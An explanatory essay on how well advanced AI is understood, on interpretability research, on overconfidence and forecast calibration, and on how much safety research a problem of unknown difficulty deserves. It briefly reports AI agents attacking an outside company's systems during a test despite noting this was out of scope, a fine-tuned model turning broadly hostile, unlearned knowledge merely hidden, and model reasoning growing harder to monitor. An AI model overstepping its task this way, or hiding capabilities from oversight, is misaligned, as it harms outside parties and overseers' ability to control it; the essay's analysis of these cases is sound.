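# How uncertainty and overconfidence about advanced AI affect research and policy

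## What is known and not known about how advanced AI systems work

Companies, governments and research funders have to make decisions about AI systems that nobody can yet fully explain. The most capable are large language models, the programs behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous they may become. A researcher, company or government acknowledges uncertainty when it says openly that it does not know something that matters to a decision. It is overconfident when it is surer of a claim than its evidence warrants, whether the claim is that AI is safe or that it is certain to end in disaster. Judging such statements takes some knowledge of how these systems work. Researchers know more about this than the common phrase "black box"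 suggests, but far less than engineers know about ordinary software.

### How a model comes about

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei contrasts language models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, whereas engineers train a language model without writing its behaviour themselves.

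They begin by choosing an architecture, a fixed scheme of arithmetic, nearly always some variant of a design called the transformer. The scheme contains a huge quantity of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters: about eight billion in a small model, and far more in the largest. At the start the weights are random and the output is gibberish. A training program then feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program compares this with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty:

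penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

The training program penalizes a model more when it gives the right token a lower probability. The penalty is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The program uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later rounds it rewards answers that people or other models rate highly, or that solve a set task. No one decides at any stage what a particular weight should stand for.

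The builders of an advanced AI system know exactly what its architecture, training procedure and final weights are. They can record every intermediate number (an "activation") that the model computes in producing an answer. Goodfire stresses in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that none of this is hidden, though the company has reason to be hopeful because its business is explaining models. Builders also know some regularities about training. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) names training data, computation and better algorithms as the three main ingredients that predictably improve performance.

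Developers generally cannot say why a model chose one word over another, or why a usually accurate model made a particular mistake. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey of the field, says that developers only need to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Amodei compares developing a model to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species, the light and the trellis but cannot predict where each branch will go.

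Builders also cannot say with confidence what a model will do in a situation unlike those they have tried. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models set to work through a task on their own) were supposed to be solving a test, but instead attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that one agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it anyway. Investigators could read this agent's reasoning afterwards, but it does not show what in the training produced it.

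### Levels of understanding

People designed the parts of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, for a purpose, but nobody designed the parts of a language model in that way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make a stronger version of this comparison in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (2025), on the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have said what every number in the program meant, including those it generated as it ran, that the number had no other meaning, and roughly how changing it would affect the program's play. This is their claim, not IBM's, and the comparison holds even if it isn't true of literally every number.

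Deep Blue's engineers had to run the program to learn what it would play, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. "Understanding" an AI system therefore covers at least three kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of the rules by which each number produces the next, which engineers have completely for both Deep Blue and language models. The second is knowledge of what the parts do, which was complete or nearly so for Deep Blue and is fragmentary for language models. The third is the ability to predict behaviour. Nobody had that fully even for Deep Blue, though its engineers knew what the program was designed to maximise and that it could do nothing except play chess.

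Much of the disagreement over whether "we understand AI" comes from people answering at different levels of explanation. Someone who says that a language model is only matrix multiplication is right about the rules of its computation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to explaining a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, in terms of quantum fields. The physics is correct but doesn't explain how the gears work.

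### How much of the inside researchers can read

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Amodei dates its first phase to 2014–2020, when researchers studying image-recognition networks found single neurons (the basic computing units of a network) that responded to wheels or to cars, and saw that the car neuron responded to wheel neurons firing underneath. Language models were harder to interpret, since most of their neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated words. This is apparently because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, which researchers call superposition.

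The partial remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a very large set. Many of these patterns, called features, correspond to something a person can name. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Its researchers could also turn features up or down. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. They then traced how features affect one another. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

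A demonstration from late 2024 comes closer to what programmers call debugging. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked the small model Llama 3.1 8B whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it answered 9.11. They had already collected the kinds of text that most strongly activated each position inside the model and trained another model to summarise them in English. Some of the strongest activations on the word "bigger" were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. 9.11 comes after 9.9 if they are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, applauded hard and observed that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

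Results like these are evidence against the claim that "nobody understands AI". People often support that claim by pointing out that no human could write a language model's internal algorithms by hand, but this is a poor test of knowledge, since doctors know a great deal about kidneys without being able to build one. Amodei himself lists economies, snowflakes and brain development as things that people understand in principle but not in detail. Some newer findings also revise older ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that single neurons, which the field had largely given up on, are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. In their tests on openly available models, selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The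 neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Amodei thought that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million identified concepts would be at most 3% of the total. Even that figure overstates what the method has achieved. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's history of the field, recounts that by 2024–2025 different teams were getting different maps of the same model, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" could fire on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no visible connection. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to what the big problems require. They also put the field at under a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's builders had, though they concede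 that they did not calculate that figure. Because there is no agreed unit for measuring this understanding, people who say "we understand some of it" and people who say "we understand almost none of it" may have the same results in mind.

Current knowledge of how AI models work already helps people find certain kinds of text and certain planted faults. It does not yet let anyone certify that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that such knowledge may never be enough on its own, because superposition and the errors built into the best tools make it hard to reach very confident conclusions, even if models cannot disguise their internal processing.

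### What developers admit

A venture capital firm told lawmakers in 2023 that recent advances had solved the black-box problem. The people who build the systems have mostly said the opposite. Yudkowsky and Soares cite acknowledgements that the problem remains from Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2024, and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei in 2025. They also cite Leo Gao, an OpenAI interpretability researcher, who thought it quite accurate to say that we don't understand how neural networks work.

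In his essay, the fullest of these admissions, Amodei argued that because developers cannot see why a model acts as it does, they cannot predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out. The same opacity makes it hard to prove that a danger is real, since nobody can observe a model forming a deceitful plan. That leaves theoretical arguments, which some people find thoroughly compelling and others laughably unconvincing, and Amodei sympathised with both reactions. Better interpretability would help to settle whether the danger is real. He saw a race between interpretability research and the growth of AI's abilities, and wanted more researchers working on interpretability, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips to buy time.

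He also wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That is well before the period he bet on, so the goal is best read as an ambition, not a forecast.

By the end of 2026, the field had changed its approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could check on current models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cited Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested, in which simply adding to or subtracting from the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods. A year later, *Interpretability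 team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had aimed for most of its history to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanation is no longer the main route to the 2027 goal, but the goal itself remains, since a physician can detect most diseases without fully understanding the body.

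One of Lindsey's reasons is a worry that people may come to understand AI systems less well. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models for alignment (how well they keep to their intended goals) was starting to get really hard and would need new techniques. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that month, called on the industry to slow down, partly because AI that helps build its successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better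 AI?* lists interpretability among the four uses he proposed for the extra time, and notes that current methods remain limited.

### Four things to be uncertain about

These admissions concern different things. Gao was talking about how the network turns an input into an output. Altman, previewing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, wrote that no one fully understands the consequences of AI's growing capability. His remark was about society, and it would still hold even if researchers knew what every weight did.

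Testers can measure a model's capabilities without understanding how it works internally, by setting tasks and scoring the results, but a failed task does not prove that the model lacks the ability. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a low score on such a model would not show that the knowledge was gone.

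The probability of serious harm from an AI system depends on how the system works and what it can do, and also on who uses it, what safeguards surround it and how institutions react. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) grants that AI may advance much more slowly than he expects and that, even if it does not, some or all of the risks he describes may never materialise. These are separate doubts, the first about future capabilities and the second about harm.

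A fourth uncertainty is how hard it will be to make AI safe. In a 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic planned for a range of cases, from safety being fairly easy to its being close to impossible. Understanding how AI systems work internally would help but would not settle the question. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that being able to read what goes on inside an AI does not automatically let you change it as you want. Conversely, a developer might contain a poorly understood system with external safeguards, such as limits on what it can access.

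People often confuse how well an AI system is understood, how dangerous it is, how well it performs, and how hard its successors will be to control. Not knowing how a system works does not imply that it is probably dangerous. A spam filter can be as opaque as a chatbot and pose no threat. Good performance on tests also does not show that anyone knows how hard the next, more capable model will be to control.

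### Chance, ignorance and missing odds

Statisticians distinguish aleatory uncertainty, the chance that remains however much one learns, from epistemic uncertainty, the ignorance that evidence could reduce. The roll of a fair die is the standard example of aleatory uncertainty, while the contents of a sealed envelope are an example of epistemic uncertainty.

Uncertainty about a language model's output comes from both chance and ignorance. Most chatbots pick each token by a weighted random draw from probabilities the model has computed, so the same question can produce different answers. The odds in each draw are known exactly, but researchers don't know why the model's weights produce those odds. An engineer can remove the chance by always taking the most likely token, but that doesn't help explain the odds.

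Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of catastrophe. In his view, the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. This view favors AI companies, because it implies that a careful developer lowers the risk. Even so, a single figure for the chance of catastrophe does combine some chance, a lot of ignorance, and a guess about what people will choose to do. Research can reduce the ignorance, but people will still have to make the choices.

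In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty, where nobody has a sound basis for stating odds. A life insurer deals with risk because it has records of millions of deaths. Some questions about AI also involve measurable risk. A company can run a fixed set of attacks against its safeguards, count how many succeed, and state a failure rate with a margin of error, valid for similar attacks. There is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI more capable than people. Forecasters can still estimate probabilities and give reasons for thinking one outcome more likely than another, but two well-informed people may start from different assumptions, and no existing data can settle their disagreement.

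Researchers can learn more about how advanced AI systems work, but it is unclear how long this will take. In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence of danger, if the danger is real. He estimated that gaining this understanding could take as long as ten years, and that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in one or two.

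## Overconfidence about AI and how it is measured

Amodei's bet that interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years is confident, but it is overconfident only if he was surer than his evidence warranted. That can't be judged from his confidence alone. Someone who is 99% sure that a familiar bridge will hold tomorrow is very confident and almost certainly justified. Someone can also be overconfident and turn out to be right, like a gambler who is certain that the next card will be red and happens to draw a red one. To call a claim about AI overconfident, a critic needs something to compare it with, such as a test result or a record of similar claims by the same person.

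### Three forms of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy tried to reconcile decades of contradictory experiments and showed that psychologists had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors.

Overestimation means thinking you performed better than you did. Their example is a student who believes he answered five questions correctly on a ten-question quiz when he got only three right. An AI safety team would overestimate itself if it expected to find nine of ten faults that colleagues had planted in a model but found only four.

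Overplacement means wrongly believing you did better than other people. A student overplaces herself if she thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her. If each of five AI developers believes its safety work is better than the median of the five, at least three are wrong.

Overprecision means being too sure that a belief is accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people a question with a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile, and requesting a range they are 90% sure contains the correct answer. About 90 of every 100 ranges should contain it. In the experiments Moore and Healy reviewed, fewer than half did. A forecaster who is 90% sure that AI will outperform most professionals at some point between 2031 and 2033 risks this error. So does anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% or 99.9% on thin evidence.

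Public arguments about AI are mostly about dates and probabilities, so overprecision is the form of overconfidence that matters most here. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues attribute it to people placing too much probability close to their favoured answer. They report that people know their knowledge is incomplete but don't know how to allow for that in the odds they give. An expert who says that nobody really knows when advanced AI will arrive may therefore still give a range of dates that is much too narrow.

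The three errors do not always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores and yet believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming any vanity. Someone who has just finished a quiz has only a rough impression of how it went, so a sensible estimate mixes that impression with what she expected beforehand:

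estimate = w × score expected beforehand + (1 − w) × impression of the actual score

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose she expected everyone, including herself, to score 5 out of 10, but the quiz was hard and they all scored 2. With a w of 0.4, she estimates her own score at 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, which is too high. She knows even less about how other people did, so w is larger for them. With a w of 0.7, she estimates their scores at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1 and wrongly concludes that she did worse than they did.

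Reverse-engineering a language model is a hard task. If the pattern found in these quiz experiments also holds in laboratories, which the experiments did not test, researchers could overestimate how much of a model they have explained while also believing that a rival team is ahead. Poor feedback on their own progress would be enough to cause this, even if they were neither boastful nor dishonest.

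### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are especially prone to overrate their understanding of how things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

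People rated their own understanding lower after trying to give an explanation. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. A person who can't name a capital notices at once, but someone who has used zippers all her life can feel that she understands them until she has to explain what the slider does to the teeth.

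Part of the reason may be that "How does this work?" has two meanings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may know which phrasing gets a good answer. But if asked how the model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", she might say that it has learned a lot of geography, which describes the result but not the steps.

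Education doesn't remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from the field they had trained in, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Perhaps people overrate their understanding of what they feel they ought to know. That would be a concern for AI researchers, who are expected to understand AI. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found a stronger illusion for topics that people thought it desirable to understand, but they found no such direct effect in a 2024 experiment with 255 students.

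Scientists can also become overconfident when a model predicts well. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, recall that Isaac Newton was asked in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but his verbal explanation would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Similarly, AI developers can predict that training with more data and computation will improve a model's performance, and this success makes it easy to feel that they know why. Shiffrin and colleagues also describe a common illusion among people who admit they don't understand something, which is to assume that the best experts do.

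In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) disputes that scientists generally suffer from such illusions. He argues that every explanation is incomplete, and that a scientist who treats hers as provisional isn't deceived. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers write down their predictions and planned analysis before they see the data. Preregistration would also help in interpretability, because a researcher who has to predict what a model will do cannot fit the explanation to the result.

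A drop in someone's self-rated understanding after they try to explain something is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments in which people rated their understanding of several items, tried to explain one, and then rated them all again. After trying to explain a zipper, participants also reported knowing less about how snow forms. The last two experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing, since rating oneself twice can itself lower the second rating. Trying to explain something therefore seems partly to cause a general loss of confidence, which could lead an expert to underrate her knowledge, so measuring that knowledge requires someone to mark her explanation.

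### Calibration and the Brier score

Probabilities are easier to check, provided there are enough of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other number she uses. The most common score for probability forecasts comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

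The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions about AI, gives each a probability of 95%, and seven come true. Her Brier score is the average squared difference between her probabilities and the outcomes, counted as 1 if a prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Each of the seven successes adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to her total, and each of the three failures adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The total is 2.725, so her score is 0.27. If she had said 70% each time, each success would have added 0.09 and each failure 0.49, for a total of 2.1 and a score of 0.21. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, which is also better than her 0.27.

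For someone who repeats one probability p when a fraction f of the events happen, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = f(1 − f) + (p − f)²

Here the first part is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and measures how mixed the outcomes were. The second is (0.95 − 0.7)² = 0.0625 and measures miscalibration. Forecasting 70% every time would remove the second part but leave the first, because it doesn't separate the seven events that will happen from the three that won't. A forecaster who gave those seven 100% and the other three 0% would score 0.

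Good forecasters do much better than 0.21 on typical questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, as of October 2025, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) scored 0.081 on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. Scores can be compared only between forecasters who answered similar questions, because anyone can get a low score on easy ones.

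Ten forecasts can be enough to suspect overconfidence. If a forecaster gives each of ten predictions a 95% chance, and those chances are accurate and the predictions independent, three or more will fail only about 1.2% of the time. A single failure would mean little, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets one in twenty such predictions wrong on average. However, predictions about AI are rarely independent. One unexpected advance can make all ten fail, and that should count as one mistake rather than several.

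### Forecasters' record on AI

The best-documented record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those concerned AI's performance on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better on all four than most participants had expected.

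| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. If the four questions had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of roughly 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen. But the questions were related, since they all depended on how fast AI would improve, so the real chance implied by those figures was much higher. Even so, the superforecasters were much too sure that progress would be slow, and in this case their overprecision led them to underestimate AI.

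The same participants who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology, so their errors about AI don't show that they were simply bad forecasters, or that forecasters always underestimate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

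Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the trend. An individual expert who is very sure that AI will soon depart from its trend, in either direction, therefore needs good evidence.

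The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the fourth round, which asked how AI will affect AI research itself, because some experts believe that AI-driven improvements in building AI will lead to an explosion of capabilities. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026 expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. A calibrated forecaster cannot know in advance which way her next revision will go, because if she did, she would make it now. One upward revision may just reflect surprising news, but a long run of them would suggest that the panel keeps giving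 too little weight to fast progress.

### The surprise of emergent misalignment

Benchmark scores are relatively easy to forecast because they follow trends. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published a result that had no earlier trend to forecast from. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on about 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained undisclosed security holes that the user hadn't asked for. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and some answers recommended that AI enslave humans. Models trained on the same insecure code did not behave this way when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment because narrow training had made the model misbehave broadly.

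Before the experimental results were published, other researchers rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in. They rated the real results as highly surprising. Because they did not know which results were real, hindsight could not influence their ratings.

It is less clear that the people who rated their surprise at the result had been overconfident. They did not give probabilities, so a Brier score cannot be calculated, and someone who had never considered the question was ignorant of the answer rather than confident in a wrong one. The result is stronger evidence of overconfidence in anyone who had claimed to know that a narrow change to a model would have narrow effects. A developer who had certified a retrained model as safe on that assumption would have been more confident than the evidence justified, even if that model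 had turned out to be harmless.

### Claiming too much and claiming too little

Researchers also overreach when they study one kind of AI and draw conclusions about all of it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) sorts systems into five types, from programs whose rules people write by hand to agents that act by themselves, and then examines recent, highly cited papers on the use of AI in government. In 41% of those papers, the conclusions were more general than the system studied could support. A paper might, for instance, study an opaque program that scores people for risk and draw a conclusion about "AI in government" that doesn't hold for a chatbot. The review also found that 31% of the papers opened with the problems of one type of system and then studied another.

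The 41% figure measures how often claims go beyond their evidence, and some of those claims may still be true. It also doesn't show whether the mistaken claims overestimate or underestimate AI systems. For example, someone who generalises from a hand-written benefits calculator to a language model may wrongly assume that the language model is as transparent, or may overlook abilities that the calculator never had.

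*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), by the language-processing researcher Samuel Bowman, warns against describing a system's abilities, or the state of knowledge, as weaker than the evidence shows. Bowman thought his colleagues were doing this while trying to resist hype. In one of his examples, researchers had shown in 2017 that adding a misleading sentence to a passage caused reading-comprehension systems to answer wrongly, and other researchers kept citing this as a weakness of current technology after newer models had largely overcome it. He argued that such claims damage the credibility researchers need when they warn about real harms, and leave society less prepared for more capable systems.

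Those who prefer to understate AI's abilities can reply that hype is more common and has far more money behind it. An employer who wrongly believes that an AI system can judge job applicants will use it on real people, whereas one who wrongly doubts it loses only some convenience. Bowman agreed that hype does harm. But while understatement is cautious when someone is deciding whether to rely on a system, it is reckless when a government is deciding whether criminals could use the same system to hack into hospitals. A model can fail a test and still have the ability being tested, as happened with the models that kept hidden "unlearned" knowledge.

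### Confident doom and confident dismissal

The most confident statements about AI concern catastrophe. On the Bankless podcast in 2023, Yudkowsky argued that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. One of his arguments compares training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but people use contraception because evolution gave them a desire for sex but no desire to maximise their descendants. Training might similarly give an AI goals that match its developers' wishes only under training conditions. He also expected that where he was wrong, the problem would turn out to be harder than he thought, because new engineering projects are seldom easier than their designers expect.

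Critics within AI safety research reject both arguments. They say that evolution could not reward ancestral humans for caring about genetic fitness, because those humans had no concept of it, whereas developers can train a model that already has some concept of human values and can penalise behaviour they dislike. They also argue that if Yudkowsky has misjudged how hard the problem is, it is more likely to be easier than he thinks, because he already considers it close to impossible. The critics add that neural networks have worked much better than he expected, and they count this against his judgement of what is hard in AI.

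Another objection is that his position looks inconsistent, because he says that nobody understands these systems but is nearly certain what they will do. His defenders answer that someone can predict a result without predicting the steps. A club player facing Deep Blue could not have predicted its next move, but could have been almost certain of losing. They think ignorance makes the danger greater, because few of the goals an AI might have would leave room for people. Critics reply that training on human writing should produce far more human goals than choosing them at random would. This is the main point of dispute, and both sides are partly guessing, because nobody has been able to inspect the goals of a superhuman system.

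Some people who dismiss the danger are just as sure. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argued that language models lack abilities even a house cat has, such as planning and understanding the physical world. One objection is that a weakness in today's models is little evidence of what later ones will lack, and that forecasters who expected AI to progress slowly have done badly.

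People who defend dismissal reply that predictions of doom have a long record of failure, and that nobody has to refute each new one in detail before ignoring it. The tournament gives them some support, since always predicting no change did well there on unlikely events. This record is a good reason to start from a low probability, but a much weaker reason to settle on zero, because none of the past predictions concerned machines more capable than people. Someone who starts low also has to be willing to raise the estimate in response to results from AI systems, or else the estimate isn't based on evidence.

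The dispute over extinction risk from AI cannot be settled by checking forecasters' calibration in the ordinary way, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. Accuracy on nearer-term questions did not clearly favor either side, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. Some people and organizations have acted on these forecasts anyway, including research institutes that changed course because they were pessimistic. Whether governments should rely on risk probabilities is a separate question.

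Critics can catch some overconfidence by checking the reasoning. If one group puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% and another at 1%, and both rely on the same public evidence, at least one of them is far off. A forecast that depends on several things all going as expected should be less certain than any one of them. Five independent steps that are each 90% likely will all hold only 59% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to an optimistic forecast that requires five safeguards to work and to a pessimistic one that requires five things to go wrong. Each side usually says that the other's forecast is the one that depends on many conditions, so a useful first step is to have both sides list their conditions and give each a probability.

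Asking for predictions that can be checked soon also helps. The next group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of superhuman AI, will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

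## How much research a problem of unknown difficulty deserves

A forecaster who wants to avoid overprecision will give a very wide range for the amount of research that AI safety needs, much like the range of cases that Anthropic planned for in 2023. Such a range may look useless to someone deciding how many researchers to pay, but it is enough for a rough calculation. It also underlies an argument that uncertainty is a reason for more research, which has four premises:

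1. A solution would be worth a great deal.
2. Nobody knows the effort needed to within a factor of ten, so an affordable amount of extra work has a fair chance of being enough.
3. New work adds to what earlier work achieved.
4. Researchers can finish the extra work before anyone needs the solution.

If all four hold, extra research has a fair chance of a large benefit. The argument is about what people should do and doesn't describe how they actually behave under uncertainty.

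### Equal odds for every tenfold range

Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, formalized the premise about unknown effort mathematically in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He contrasts giving every child a laptop, which is hard but whose cost a planner could estimate fairly well, with building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values, where nobody is sure of even the order of magnitude of the effort required. As a rough test, he considers a problem's difficulty unknown if no tenfold range of effort has more than a 30% chance of containing the amount needed to solve it.

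He assumes that each problem has a threshold. Any effort below it achieves nothing, and effort that reaches it solves the problem completely. If the threshold is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between a lower limit y and an upper limit z, the chance of success with total effort x is:

chance of success = ln(x/y) / ln(z/y)

Suppose AI safety needs between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years of work, with a 25% chance for each of the four tenfold ranges in that span. If researchers have already spent 1,000 researcher-years without success, the lowest range is ruled out and the other three have a one-third chance each. The chance that another 1,000 researcher-years will be enough is ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10%. At $500,000 per researcher-year, doubling the effort would cost $500 million, which would be worth it if a solution were worth more than about $5 billion.

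Someone certain that the problem needs 1,000,000 researcher-years sees no gain from this doubling, because it would leave her 998,000 short, and neither does someone certain that the problem is already solved. But someone certain that it needs 1,500 would value the doubling ten times as much as the uncertain person would. Uncertainty therefore favours more research only in comparison with thinking the problem hopeless or already solved. Even the pessimist might pay for the whole million researcher-years if she could afford them and the solution was valuable enough, but she wouldn't pay for the next thousand alone.

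Each further doubling adds the same ten percentage points but costs twice as much as the one before, so a dollar buys more when a field is small. In a follow-up post, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt turned this into a formula for money:

benefit per extra dollar = (p × yearly benefit of a solution) / (yearly spending × ln m)

Here p is the chance of success by the time total research has grown m-fold. For fusion, he supposed a 50% chance of success by the time research had grown a hundredfold, a yearly benefit of $1 trillion and yearly spending of $5 billion. An extra dollar of spending would then yield about $22 of benefit, mainly by making the solution arrive sooner. He also considered a problem that has at least an even chance of being solved before research grows a thousandfold, and a single funder who could earn 3% interest by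 waiting. That funder should have spent about twice the yearly benefit in total. He expected his simplifications to make such answers wrong by a factor of perhaps two or three.

### How much the range matters

The upper limit in these calculations is little more than a guess, but it affects the result less than one might expect. Raising the limit from a million researcher-years to a billion only halves the chance that doubling the research will solve the problem, from 10% to 5%, because the formula uses the limit's logarithm.

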